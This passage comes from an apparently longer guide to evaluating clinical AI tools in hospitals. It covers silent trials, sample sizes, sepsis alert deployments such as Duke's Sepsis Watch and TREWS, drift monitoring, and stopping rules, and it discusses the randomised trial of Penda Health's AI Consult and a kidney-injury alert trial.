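A team in Toronto had a model that used ultrasound images of children's swollen kidneys to estimate which ones would need surgery for a blockage. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model's AUROC was 0.90 on images set aside from the original collection. When the team ran it silently on another 523 kidneys in 2020, the AUROC was 0.50, no better than guessing. At the threshold they had chosen, it flagged every kidney, including the 387 that had no blockage.

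The team first suspected a change in the patients, who were younger than before and more often had the blockage on the right side. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. The main cause was a change in the images' file format from JPEG to PNG. Converting the new images to JPEG before the model read them raised the AUROC to 0.85. The team then retrained the model with the new images included, and its AUROC reached 0.91 in a second silent trial on 711 kidneys.

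### What to log and who decides

The team should fix the tool's version before the silent run and restart the count if anyone changes it. Before anyone sees results, the team should also write down which results would permit a launch. The conditions in this table are for a sepsis tool at an invented hospital.

| What to log | What it shows | Condition for launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every score and its time | Alerts a day at each threshold | No more than 20 on 95% of days |
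| Time between new data and the next score | Delay | Under 15 minutes for 95% of scores |
| Patients who never get a usable score | Coverage | Under 5%, with another way to screen them |
| Inputs missing at each score | Whether data arrive before the decision | No worse than in the earlier check of past records |
| First order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture | Whether the alert would have told clinicians anything new | At least half of correct alerts come first |
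| Whether and when the patient had sepsis | Sensitivity and positive predictive value | Lower ends of the 95% confidence intervals above 50% and 10% |

Only the last row needs clinical judgement. Two clinicians who can't see the scores should label each case using a written definition, and a third should settle disagreements. They can't read every record, but they can review those that a computer rule flags as likely cases, plus a random sample of the rest to estimate how many cases the rule misses.

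Silent running also produces more reliable labels than live use, because a visible alert may prompt clinicians to place the same orders that researchers use to identify sepsis. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated the accuracy they measured for the second version of Epic's model in 2026. They write that testing both versions silently would have been better, but that the hospitals already depended on the models for patient care.

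The people who will live with the result, such as the unit's senior doctor and nurse, should decide whether to launch the tool, together with someone responsible for patient safety. The vendor and the hospital's own developers should present the evidence but not vote. When an NHS team tested a tool that prioritises chest X-rays, the hospitals' governance teams approved the silent run as a service evaluation, according to *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection*. The results then went into a safety case, a document that sets out why the hospital considers the software safe.

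Good results from a silent run justify only a small launch. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (2026) points out that silent running tests whether a tool works technically and fits the workflow, but that measuring its benefits and the unnecessary reviews it causes requires a separate comparison. Staff have also not yet responded to any alerts, so how they will respond is unknown.

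### How long to run it

The length depends on how precisely the hospital wants to know the tool's accuracy. For a 95% confidence interval, the number of cases needed is roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

where p is the expected share and d is the acceptable margin of error. If the hospital expects 15% of alerts to be correct and wants to know the figure to within 3 points, it needs 3.84 × 0.15 × 0.85 ÷ 0.03², or about 544 alerts. If it expects a sensitivity of 60% and wants to know it to within 5 points, it needs 3.84 × 0.60 × 0.40 ÷ 0.05², or about 369 patients with sepsis.

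The next table applies these numbers to two of the health systems in Wong and colleagues' study, using the daily alerts estimated earlier.

| | University of Michigan | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|
| First alerts a day | 51 | 13 |
| Days to collect 544 alerts | 11 | 42 |
| Sepsis cases a day | 11.2 | 4.8 |
| Days to collect 369 cases | 33 | 77 |

Sensitivity takes longer to measure in both places, so it determines the length of the run. A hospital that wants a shorter run could accept a margin of 10 points, which needs only 92 cases, or 19 days at MetroHealth. But such a short run could easily miss a fault that appears only at month end or when the laboratory is short of staff. Each patient should count once, because ten alerts about one patient provide much less information than alerts about ten patients.

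Checking particular groups takes longer still. If a quarter of the 369 patients are over 80, the margin of error for that group is about 10 points. The hospital also has to wait for outcomes, so testing a tool that predicts readmission within 30 days takes another month after the last patient goes home.

### A vendor's sepsis model for children

Sepsis is much rarer in children. *Early clinical evaluation of a vendor developed pediatric artificial intelligence sepsis model* (2025) covers two emergency departments of a large children's health system, which had 1,855 sepsis cases from January 2021 to April 2024, or about 1.6 a day. At that rate, collecting 369 cases would take nearly eight months.

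The tool showed nurses an interruptive alert, which led staff to gather and discuss the child. The researchers found that, at the threshold and times used in practice, it performed substantially worse than the vendor had reported. They attribute this to differences in workflow, documentation and patients. Sepsis occurred in only 0.34% of visits after the launch, so even if a tool caught 80% of cases with a specificity of 95%, only about one alert in 19 would be correct.

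*Development and Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Predictive Model*, a separate study that may concern a different product, tested a vendor's model on children bound for intensive care who had received fluids but no antibiotics. The vendor's model performed badly, with an AUROC of 0.575, against 0.818 for a model the researchers built themselves. The comparison favours the local model because the researchers designed it specifically for these children. When they ran it silently on 1,058 encounters, it had a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 60%, close to its earlier test results.

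Care became somewhat faster after the two emergency departments introduced the alert. Children with sepsis received their first fluids 16.7 minutes sooner on average, and the mean time to antibiotics fell from 112 to 102 minutes, a borderline result. The share of children who died within 30 days fell from 6.1% (45 of 741) to 4.7% (52 of 1,114), which could be due to chance.

Mortality could also have fallen partly because more mild cases were counted. At the earlier rate of sepsis, the second period would have had about 915 cases, roughly 200 fewer than it did. If the alert led staff to find and treat 200 milder cases, and all those patients would have survived anyway, mortality among the rest was 52 of 915, or 5.7%. The extra cases may equally have come from a rise in serious infections, and the totals aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

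### Sepsis Watch at Duke

Duke University Hospital in North Carolina spent more than two years preparing Sepsis Watch, a deep-learning tool for its emergency department, before launching it in November 2018. *Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* (Sendak, Ratliff and colleagues, 2020) describes the work. Earlier warning systems at Duke had worn out staff with alarms and had not improved outcomes, so the team sent the new tool's output to the rapid response nurses, who respond when a patient anywhere in the hospital suddenly gets worse.

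One nurse on each 12-hour shift carried a tablet that listed the emergency department's patients. When a patient met the criteria for sepsis, or the model rated them as high risk, the nurse looked at the record and phoned the emergency doctor. If the doctor confirmed that the patient needed treatment for sepsis, the nurse moved them to a treatment list that tracked the tests and drugs due within three and six hours. Emergency staff still gave all the treatment.

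Sepsis Watch ran silently for three months before launch. The team corrected inputs whose format had changed, and left one complicated part of the model out of the launched version because this reduced accuracy only slightly. They set the alert threshold with a limit of four high-risk alerts an hour for one nurse in mind. The actual number was far lower. About 14 patients a day met the criteria and seven were at high risk, which meant roughly ten phone calls a shift.

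Senior clinicians reviewed 50 high-risk cases from the silent period, each after a 72-hour delay. They had instructions to contact the ward if a patient needed immediate action. Any hospital needs such a rule, because doctors can't ignore a patient in danger for the sake of a test.

In the last month, the team worked mostly on building relationships between the rapid response nurses and the emergency doctors. The two groups had rarely dealt with each other, but the nurses would now call the doctors every day. The team spent nearly a dozen hours a week on this for four weeks, while the statisticians and developers mostly stayed away. The nurses trained in person on a test version of the tool with invented patients, and the emergency department's director told the doctors when to expect the first call.

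Some of the plan still proved wrong. At first the nurses phoned a charge nurse, who was supposed to pass messages on, but the team soon had them phone the patient's own nurse. The nurses also kept paper notes beside the tablet, so the developers added longer comments and a mark for treatments that doctors had ordered but nobody had yet given.

Sendak and colleagues put the staff time at about 8,000 hours, or about four people working full time for a year, not counting students and trainees. A hospital that buys a finished model saves the time Duke spent building one, but it still has to train staff and introduce people to each other.

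In *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025) tested the model on 205,005 past encounters from Summa Health, a community health system. The AUROC ranged from 0.906 to 0.960 across four emergency departments, a much narrower range than for Epic's first model. The area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the positive predictive value averaged over all levels of sensitivity, was 0.177 to 0.252. So the model also ranked patients by risk well in these departments, but most alerts would probably still be false.

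Duke's model uses antibiotics and lactate tests as inputs, so some of its accuracy may reflect what clinicians already suspected. The records from Summa can be used to test the model, but not whether a nurse's phone call there would bring a doctor to the bedside sooner.

### A staged launch

A hospital can begin with one unit that has a willing senior nurse and enough patients to produce several alerts a day. For the first two weeks, someone from the project should be on the unit to watch how staff respond. If the results are good after two months, the hospital adds two or three units, including one whose staff are not enthusiastic about the tool.

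Training should cover what information the tool lacks, show examples of wrong alerts, and reach night and temporary staff. Training alone may not be enough, since clinicians at Penda's clinics began acting on more alerts only once coaching started. Staff should also know which nurse or doctor on the unit handles complaints, and that person should answer each one within a day or two, even if only to say that nothing will change. Duke's nurses had a two-minute feedback form on their tablet.

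A hospital needs to set its conditions for stopping the tool before launch, when nobody yet has a success to defend. Here are some for the invented hospital.

| What happens | Response | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|
| An alert appears in the wrong patient's record | Switch the tool off at once | The nurse in charge |
| The tool delays urgent treatment | Switch it off at once and investigate | Any senior clinician on duty |
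| Fewer than 8 of the last 100 alerts were correct | Return to silent running | The unit's senior doctor |
| Staff answer fewer than half of alerts on time for two weeks | Pause and find out why | The unit's senior nurse |
| No new scores for an hour | Tell staff to screen patients by hand | The technician on call |

The third condition assumes that 15% of alerts are normally correct. At that rate, fewer than eight of 100 alerts would be correct only about 1% of the time. If the rate fell to 5%, the rule would detect the drop 87% of the time. A unit with five alerts a day would need 20 days to collect 100, so staff complaints may well reveal the problem first.

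Hospitals seem more likely to neglect this part of the preparation than the contract. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps*, a September 2026 study that produced a checklist for the NHS, looked back at two AI deployments. When the tools went live, data protection and procurement were more complete than staff readiness, local validation, monitoring and rules for stopping them. Two deployments is a very small sample, and the researchers did not test whether different assessors would have scored them alike.

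### What changes after the launch

A tool's results can get worse even if nobody changes it. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, an October 2026 review, lists changes in patients, clinical practice, devices, coding and incoming data among the causes. This loss of fit, called drift, can be gradual or sudden. Tools based on language models have further sources of change. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) notes that providers release new versions, organisations adjust prompts, and the documents a model draws on change.

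| Change | Example | Logged measure that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | A flu epidemic fills the wards | Share of patients flagged each day |
| Clinical practice | Doctors start ordering lactate for everyone with a fever | How often each input is present |
| Coding | The laboratory renames its white-cell test | Missing values for that input jump overnight |
| Equipment | New thermometers read 0.3°C higher | Average of each input |
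| Software version | The provider replaces the language model | Version number, and answers to a fixed set of test cases |
| Clinicians' habits | Nurses close alerts without reading them | Override rate, time to answer, and how often an examination follows |

Duke built a web page that showed daily and weekly counts and averages for the model's inputs and outputs. These are easy to monitor because nobody has to label cases. Measuring positive predictive value does require labels, so a hospital might check 50 to 100 alerts a month. It should also split the results by site and patient group because, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, a system can stay accurate overall while getting worse in one hospital or with one generation of equipment.

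A successful tool can make its own measured performance look worse. If a nurse responds to an alert and the patient gets antibiotics before any organ fails, the record may show no sepsis, and the alert counts as false. A model retrained on such records could learn to rate similar patients as low risk. Sendak and colleagues describe these feedback loops as an unsolved problem. Comparing the tool's performance with its results from the silent run helps a little, because no alerts influenced care then.

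### The surge of sepsis alerts in 2020

Drift can happen quickly, as it did in the early weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, counted the alerts that Epic's first sepsis model would have raised at a threshold of 6, with at most one per patient per day. Week 0 is the week of each hospital's first COVID-19 case.

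| Week | Patients in hospital | Alerts a day | Share of patients flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| 0 | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 1 | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 2 | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 3 | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 5 | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

Between the third week before the first case and the third week after it, alerts rose by 43% although the number of patients fell by 35%. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. That alone would raise the share of patients flagged but not the total number of alerts, so the extra 410 alerts a day must have come from new patients or from existing patients getting worse.

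The University of Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported getting too many. In these combined figures, the share of patients flagged had stayed at 9% or 10% for eight weeks before the pandemic, so a warning set at 13% would have gone off in week 2. A single hospital's numbers vary more, so Michigan might have needed a wider margin.

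Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, and some of the extra alerts may have been correct in that the patients were dangerously ill. Pausing the alerts could still have been right, because many hospitals had built their response around bacterial sepsis. A nurse who already knows that every patient on the ward has COVID-19 also learns little from an alert for each one.

### Do clinicians keep watching after launch?

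In *AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight*, Yesil (November 2026) reported that a review of 12 studies of clinical AI deployments found none with a formal mechanism for continuing clinician oversight. Yesil does not name the review, so the count is hard to check. The count also does not support Yesil's broader claim that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live".

A hospital may have an oversight mechanism even if the study describing it reports none. Many papers about deployments end soon after the launch, so they may leave out a committee that meets the following year. Even if all 12 hospitals had no such oversight and were a random sample, up to 22% of deployments could still have it. At Duke, a committee of nurses, doctors and managers oversaw the tool. It received weekly reports on the number of patients and the treatments completed on time, and approved every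 change to the tool.

There is better evidence for the weaker claim that hospitals publish little about what they do after launch. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a July 2026 review, found that papers repeatedly recommended owners, feedback channels and ways to retire a model, but offered limited direct evidence of how organisations monitor, adapt or retire one. A hospital can check whether its own tools have oversight by asking when the responsible clinicians last met and what they changed.

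### Updating or withdrawing a tool

An update can change the alerts as much as a new tool would, so it needs its own silent run. The hospital can keep the old version live while the new one runs silently on the same patients. It should keep the old version ready in case the new one fails, but this may not be possible with a language model if the provider has shut the old one down. The contract should therefore require enough notice of any change to repeat the tests.

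The maker of a medical device may also need the regulator's permission to update it. The FDA can approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Ethical Foundations of Cardiothoracic Surgery*, the agency's 2025 guidance requires the plan to describe the intended changes, how the maker will validate them, and their likely impact. A plan for a sepsis monitor might allow yearly retraining on recent patients with the same inputs, if sensitivity on a fixed set of records falls by no more than two points. The plan would not cover adding nurses' notes as an input. Even when a plan covers an update, the hospital has to check how many alerts the updated tool produces on its own wards.

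Withdrawing a tool takes preparation too. Staff may have stopped using the paper checklist it replaced, and some patients will be on the tool's list when the hospital switches it off. Someone has to hand those patients over, restore the old way of screening and tell every shift that the tool is off. The hospital should keep the tool's logs, which it may need for an investigation.

In August 2025, about three years after Epic released the second version of its sepsis model, 95 health care organisations used it and more than 100 still used the first. Wong and colleagues published these figures, which came from Epic, in their 2026 validation. They give no reason for the delay, but the work of switching may explain it. An organisation has to match its data to the new model, train it on past patients and choose a new threshold. A small hospital with one sepsis case every two days would need two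 years to measure the model's sensitivity to within five percentage points.

Hospitals also had little independent evidence to act on, since the first large study to show that version 2 was more accurate at several health systems appeared only in February 2026. But they had known about the first version's weaknesses since 2021, and could have switched off its alerts without a new model. Somebody has to take responsibility for turning off a sepsis alert, while leaving it on requires no decision. If the original approval set a date for switching the tool off unless the committee renewed it, keeping it on would require a decision.

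### Loss of skill

Clinicians who rely on a tool may get worse at working without it. The best-known evidence comes from four centres in Poland that introduced software for finding polyps during colonoscopy. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) looked only at colonoscopies done without the software. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a common type of polyp, in 28.4% of these patients (226 of 795) before the centres introduced the software and in 22.4% (145 of 648) afterwards.

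The study compared two periods, so a change in patients or workload could explain some of the fall. It also can't show whether the doctors had lost skill or were paying less attention, and reduced attention might be quicker to reverse. The polyp software marks the screen throughout the procedure, so the result may not apply to a sepsis alert that a nurse sees a few times a week. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a May 2026 review of reviews, lists loss of skill among the harms that researchers still need to work out how to measure.

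A hospital can roughly measure how much staff rely on its tool's alerts by tracking the patients the tool misses. At a sensitivity of 60%, Michigan's tool would miss between four and five sepsis patients a day, and clinicians would have to recognise them unaided. The silent run shows how long similar patients waited for antibiotics before the launch. If missed patients wait longer a year after the launch, but flagged patients don't, staff may have come to treat the absence of an alert as reassurance.

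Staff also need their old skills when the tool fails. Sepsis Watch was available for 99.34% of its six-month pilot, which left about 29 hours without it.

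## Measuring whether patients do better

A hospital's logs can show that a tool is running and that staff answer its alerts. To find out whether patients do better, evaluators have to compare them with similar patients whose clinicians work without the tool. The result depends on what the evaluators measure and how they form the comparison group.

### From use to health

This table orders the possible measures for a sepsis tool, from the easiest to collect to the most important.

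| Level | Example | Time needed | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use | Share of alerts that staff answer within 15 minutes | Days | Whether they did anything about them |
| Decisions | Share of flagged patients for whom a doctor orders antibiotics | Weeks | Whether those patients needed antibiotics |
| Care received | Time from arrival to the first dose | Weeks | Whether the earlier dose made a difference |
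| Health | Deaths within 90 days | Months or years | Which part of the programme was responsible |

The effect usually shrinks at each level. Suppose the tool correctly flags 100 patients with sepsis, and staff answer 80 of the alerts on time. Doctors are already treating 50 of those 80 patients, so the alert speeds up treatment for the other 30, which saves one life. The tool is worth having, but measuring only the answered alerts would greatly overstate its benefit, and a small study that counted deaths would probably miss it.

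Evaluators should choose one main measure and at least one measure of harm, such as unnecessary antibiotics, before they see any results. If they test 20 independent measures on a tool that does nothing, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant.

They should also count deaths among all patients on the ward, not only those diagnosed with sepsis, in case the tool leads staff to diagnose milder cases, as may have happened at the two children's emergency departments described earlier.

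### Why researchers randomise clinicians or wards

Randomly assigning each patient to care with or without the tool is the simplest way to form two similar groups, but clinicians remember the tool's advice. For example, AI Consult, the language-model tool at Penda Health's clinics in Kenya, might remind a clinical officer to count a coughing child's breaths. The next day, she sees another coughing child with the tool switched off and counts the breaths anyway. The second child gets better care because of the tool but is counted in the group without it, so the trial underestimates the tool's benefit. Clinicians did learn from the tool in the 2025 study of AI Consult, where those who had it gradually made fewer of the mistakes that set off its red alerts.

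Randomising clinicians avoids this problem, but it makes each patient less informative. One clinician's patients tend to have similar results because the same person treats them all. Researchers allow for this with the design effect, the factor by which they have to enlarge the study:

design effect = 1 + (patients per clinician − 1) × intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation measures how alike one clinician's patients are, from 0 (no more alike than patients of different clinicians) to 1 (identical). For the later trial of AI Consult, Agweyu and colleagues expected about 90 patients per clinician and a design effect of 1.5, which implies a correlation of only 0.006. Even so, 9,000 patients would provide only as much information as 6,000 randomised individually.

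The design effect increases with the number of patients at each health centre. A study with 660 patients at each centre, and a correlation of 0.025 between patients at the same centre, has a design effect of more than 17. At that size, adding centres improves precision far more than adding patients at each centre.

Hospital alerts often go to a whole team, so researchers may randomise wards rather than individual patients. In a stepped-wedge trial, every ward starts without the tool, and the researchers switch it on in a few more wards at a time, in random order. A hospital that already plans to introduce a tool in stages can run such a trial at little extra cost by drawing the order at random. The analysis has to adjust for the date, because most observations with the tool come later than those without it.

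### The randomised trial of AI Consult

Agweyu and colleagues ran their trial at 16 Penda clinics between 22 April and 16 July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients.

The main measure was treatment failure within 14 days, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Research assistants who did not know which clinicians had the tool phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two family physicians from a panel of six then reviewed each reported event, also without knowing whether the patient's clinician had the tool.

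| | With AI Consult | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical officers | 52 | 51 |
| Patients analysed | 4,693 | 4,654 |
| Treatment failures | 102 (2.2%) | 94 (2.0%) |
| Admitted to hospital or died | 14 (0.3%) | 17 (0.4%) |
| Median length of visit | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |

After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio for treatment failure was 0.77, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.55 to 1.08. The best estimate is that the tool lowered the odds of failure by 23%. Because the data are also compatible with anything from a 45% reduction to an 8% increase, the trial did not show that patients did better.

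The analysis left out 254 patients who saw more than one clinical officer and 90 whom the callers could not follow up, 61 of them in the AI group. Those 90 were less than 1% of the patients enrolled, but the whole trial had only 196 treatment failures, so the missing outcomes could have changed the result slightly.

OpenAI had a smaller role than in the 2025 study. It gave Penda computing credits and technical help with the tool, but took no part in designing, analysing or writing up the trial. Two of the researchers hold stock options in Penda.

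### How raw and adjusted results can disagree

The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI Consult, but the adjusted odds of failure were lower. This can happen if the group with the tool has a larger share of its patients at clinics where failure is common. Here is an invented example with two clinics.

| | Failures with the tool | Failures without it |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 60 of 2,000 (3.0%) | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) |
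| Clinic B | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) | 20 of 2,000 (1.0%) |
| Both | 68 of 3,000 (2.3%) | 60 of 3,000 (2.0%) |

At each clinic, fewer patients fail with the tool than without it, but more fail with it overall, because two-thirds of its patients attend clinic A. Comparing patients within each clinic removes this distortion.

Penda's patients were spread just as unevenly. At the Kawangware clinic, 329 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 24 saw one without it. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. Agweyu and colleagues do not explain why their raw and adjusted results differ, but this uneven spread is a plausible reason. Randomising 103 clinicians can easily leave such imbalances, whereas randomising more than 9,000 patients rarely would.

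The adjusted figure was the trial's main analysis and is the better one to use, but it should be reported with the raw rate. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reported a "23% decrease in treatment failures" that was not statistically significant, but did not mention that the raw rate was slightly higher with the tool.

In absolute terms, the adjusted estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but these are not 14 separate confirmations, because each clinic had only about 12 failures and the statistical model pulls the estimates for small clinics towards the overall average.

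### Better notes and partly followed advice

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits, and it rated those from clinicians with AI Consult higher. With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis, 1.71 for the treatment plan and 1.68 for completeness. But clinicians could copy parts of the tool's suggestions into the record, so the model may have written some of the text in the better notes.

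Measures more directly tied to patient care changed less. Among patients with a fever, 76% in the AI group and 79% in the other group received antibiotics. The trial found no clear difference in how clinicians diagnosed or treated high blood pressure or managed malnutrition in children. Spending on antibiotics was $0.15 lower per patient with the tool, while running the model cost $0.04. The saving is encouraging, but the researchers had not planned this comparison in advance, and the $0.04 excludes staff and maintenance.

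Visits took a median of 11 minutes in both groups, though a more sensitive test suggested that they were slightly longer with the tool, by a minute at most. In the 2025 study, the gap was 3.4 minutes, so the tool may add less time than it first appeared to, perhaps because clinicians had become used to it.

Poor advice doesn't seem to explain the lack of a clear benefit. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts.

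| Panel's view of the advice | Share | What the clinician did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 49.4% | Followed it fully | 19.5% |
| Mostly safe and appropriate | 42.4% | Followed it partly | 57.3% |
| Neutral | 4.0% | Did not follow it | 23.2% |
| Somewhat or clearly unsafe or inappropriate | 4.2% | | |

The panel rated nearly 92% of the advice as good, but clinicians fully followed only a fifth of it. The panel considered the clinician's choice about whether to follow the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. If the panel was right, following more of the advice might have helped more patients. But the panel's physicians judged from written records, and the treating clinicians may have had good reasons that nobody wrote down.

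The tool also had little room to improve outcomes. About 98% of patients in both groups had no treatment failure, since most people who visit a primary-care clinic recover. Penda already audits its clinicians' work, so a clinic with weaker care might gain more from the same tool.

### Why rare outcomes need so many patients

The researchers had designed the trial to detect a fall in treatment failure from 2% to 1%. Halving failures is a lot to expect from software that clinicians are free to ignore. To have an 80% chance of detecting a change from p₁ to p₂ at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs roughly

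n = 7.84 × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The table applies this formula to several outcomes. The last column uses the trial's design effect of 1.5 for all of them, although the true value would vary by outcome.

| Change to detect | Patients in both groups | With design effect |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment errors in the notes, 57% to 49% (as in the 2025 study) | 1,200 | 1,800 |
| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.0% | 4,600 | 6,900 |
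| Treatment failure, 2.0% to 1.5% | 21,600 | 32,300 |
| Hospital admission or death, 0.4% to 0.3% | 109,000 | 164,000 |

In simulations by Agweyu and colleagues, a trial likewise needed more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that the number was about 139,000. At the pace of the 2025 trial, enrolling 164,000 patients at the same clinics would take almost four years. By then Penda would probably have replaced the model, GPT-4o, so the result would describe a tool no longer in use.

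A trial of one common condition can be much smaller. Researchers would need about 770 patients, or 1,150 with the same design effect, to detect a rise from 50% to 60% in the share whose blood pressure is under control. But they could not tell from the result whether the tool helps a child with pneumonia. For a general-purpose tool, several trials of this kind may be more useful than one very large trial.

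### Checking the advice against a second examination

Reviewers who read only a clinician's notes cannot tell whether the clinician missed something that the notes leave out. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by having a physician examine the same patients. The study involved 21 community health workers with three-year diplomas at two private clinics in Kano, Nigeria.

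A health worker first saw the patient and wrote a plan. A language model commented on the plan, and the health worker could then revise it. A physician then examined the patient independently and provided the treatment, so nobody's care depended on the model. Research staff also offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms. The physician compared the health worker's two plans without being told which one was written after the model's comments.

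Health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of the 660 patients and their diagnoses for 41%. They reported that the model had helped them provide better care in 95% of cases. But the physicians found an error in 64% of the original plans, and the error rate for the revised plans was only 0.9 points lower. The confidence interval runs from a fall of about 4 points to a rise of 2, so a large improvement is unlikely. Revised plans were slightly less likely to leave out a needed drug, but they included more tests that the physicians thought useless.

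The laboratory results are consistent with this. After receiving the model's advice, health workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more tests for urinary infection, and one of each was positive. They ordered fewer unnecessary malaria tests. The share of patients who would have received the wrong treatment for one of the three conditions hardly changed.

Three academic physicians then reviewed the written plans for 59 of the patients, and they were far more impressed.

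| Same 59 patients | On-site physicians | Academic reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Original plans with an error | 93% | 63% |
| Change after the model's advice | −4 points | −16 points |
| 95% confidence interval | −13 to +6 | −24 to −7 |

The academic reviewers and the on-site physicians disagreed mostly about patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. The model prompted health workers to do more about it, and the reviewers gave this more credit than the physicians did. The reviewers may have better understood the long-term danger. The physicians, having met the patients, may have doubted that more treatment would work or that it was what the patient needed that day.

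This matters for AI Consult because its clearest benefits were found by reviewers reading notes. Better notes may reflect better care or only better writing. The Nigerian results don't show which was true at Penda, because the Nigerian health workers had less training, used a different system and knew that their plans would not affect anyone. The 59 patients were also a selected group, and the two confidence intervals overlap.

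The on-site physicians are also an imperfect standard, since they ordered no test for most of the patients who turned out to have anaemia or a urinary infection. But if only the measure based on notes improves, out of several available, an evaluator should be cautious about claiming that patients benefited.

Health workers were also only slightly better than random at choosing which of the model's suggested changes to adopt. Of all the changes it suggested, 53% would have brought the plan closer to the physician's, compared with 58% of those the health workers adopted.

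### TREWS and the patients whose doctors responded quickly

TREWS is a sepsis monitor developed at Johns Hopkins University. The FDA cleared Bayesian Health's version in 2026. The best-known figure about TREWS, an 18.7% relative reduction in deaths, comes from a study of 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. According to the review *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism*, the adjusted death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians confirmed the alert within three hours.

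All these patients had an alert, so the study compared those whose clinicians responded quickly with those whose clinicians did not. The study did not randomly assign patients to these groups. Some commentators miss this; for example, *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* describes the research as a trial that showed reduced sepsis mortality.

Doctors may confirm sepsis fastest in patients who were more likely to survive anyway. A woman of 45 with a high fever and an obvious urinary infection is easy to recognise and usually easy to treat. A man of 80 with heart failure, confusion and no fever is harder to diagnose and more likely to die, with or without an alert. Quick responses may also come from better doctors or wards with enough nurses on shift, and either could save lives even if the tool had no effect.

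A moderate difference of this kind could produce the result. Suppose some unrecorded feature doubles a patient's risk of death, and 20% of the patients with a quick response have it, compared with 50% of the others. The death rate in the quick-response group would then be 20% lower (1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.8), even if the alert had no effect.

The TREWS researchers had anticipated much of this. They included only patients whose alert came before their first antibiotics, and they adjusted for how ill the patients were and how they presented. They also found a larger reduction among patients whom the system had rated at high risk, where faster treatment should matter most. All this makes the result more credible than a raw comparison, but the researchers could adjust only for what was in the record, which doesn't include how attentive a doctor was.

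The study does provide good evidence that staff used the tool. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption*, a paper based on interviews with clinicians about TREWS, reports that staff entered an evaluation for 89% of 31,591 alerts, 73% of them within three hours. They confirmed sepsis in 38% of the alerts they evaluated. Researchers could test whether the tool saved lives by comparing all patients on wards with TREWS to all patients on wards without it, regardless of how quickly staff responded.

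Few researchers have done so for tools of this type. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention*, a review of 11 studies of machine-learning sepsis alerts, found that only three measured the alerts' effect on real care. In one of these, a randomised trial in Thailand, 68% of patients with sepsis received antibiotics within an hour with the alert, compared with about 60% without it. This is a gain in the care patients received, which is the third level in the table at the start of this section.

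### A kidney alert and unexplained deaths

Studies of kidney alerts show why the missing randomisation matters. Acute kidney injury is a sudden loss of kidney function that doctors often overlook. Hospitals have installed alerts for it, assuming the alerts could do little harm. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, which reports a randomised trial, counted ten earlier non-randomised studies, seven of which found that patients did better. The three earlier randomised trials suggested less benefit and possible harm.

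The largest concern came from *Electronic health record alerts for acute kidney injury* (Wilson, Martin and colleagues, 2021), a trial that randomised 6,030 patients at six American hospitals. The researchers randomised patients because many different clinicians look after each person in hospital. The alerts reached a median of seven per patient. Doctors could therefore apply what they learned from one patient's alert to the next patient, but the researchers found no sign that the effect faded over time.

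A message appeared whenever a doctor or other clinician who could order treatment opened the patient's record. It reported the kidney injury, linked to a set of tests, and let the clinician agree or disagree with the diagnosis. It did not identify which of the patient's drugs might be harming the kidneys, and nurses and pharmacists never saw it.

Clinicians ordered slightly more fluids and urine tests for patients with alerts. But 21.3% of those patients got worse, needed dialysis or died within 14 days, compared with 20.9% of patients without alerts. In both groups, 8.9% of patients died. Results differed greatly between hospitals.

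| Deaths within 14 days | With alerts | Without | Relative risk (95% CI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four teaching hospitals | 213 of 2,680 (7.9%) | 232 of 2,585 (9.0%) | 0.89 (0.74 to 1.06) |
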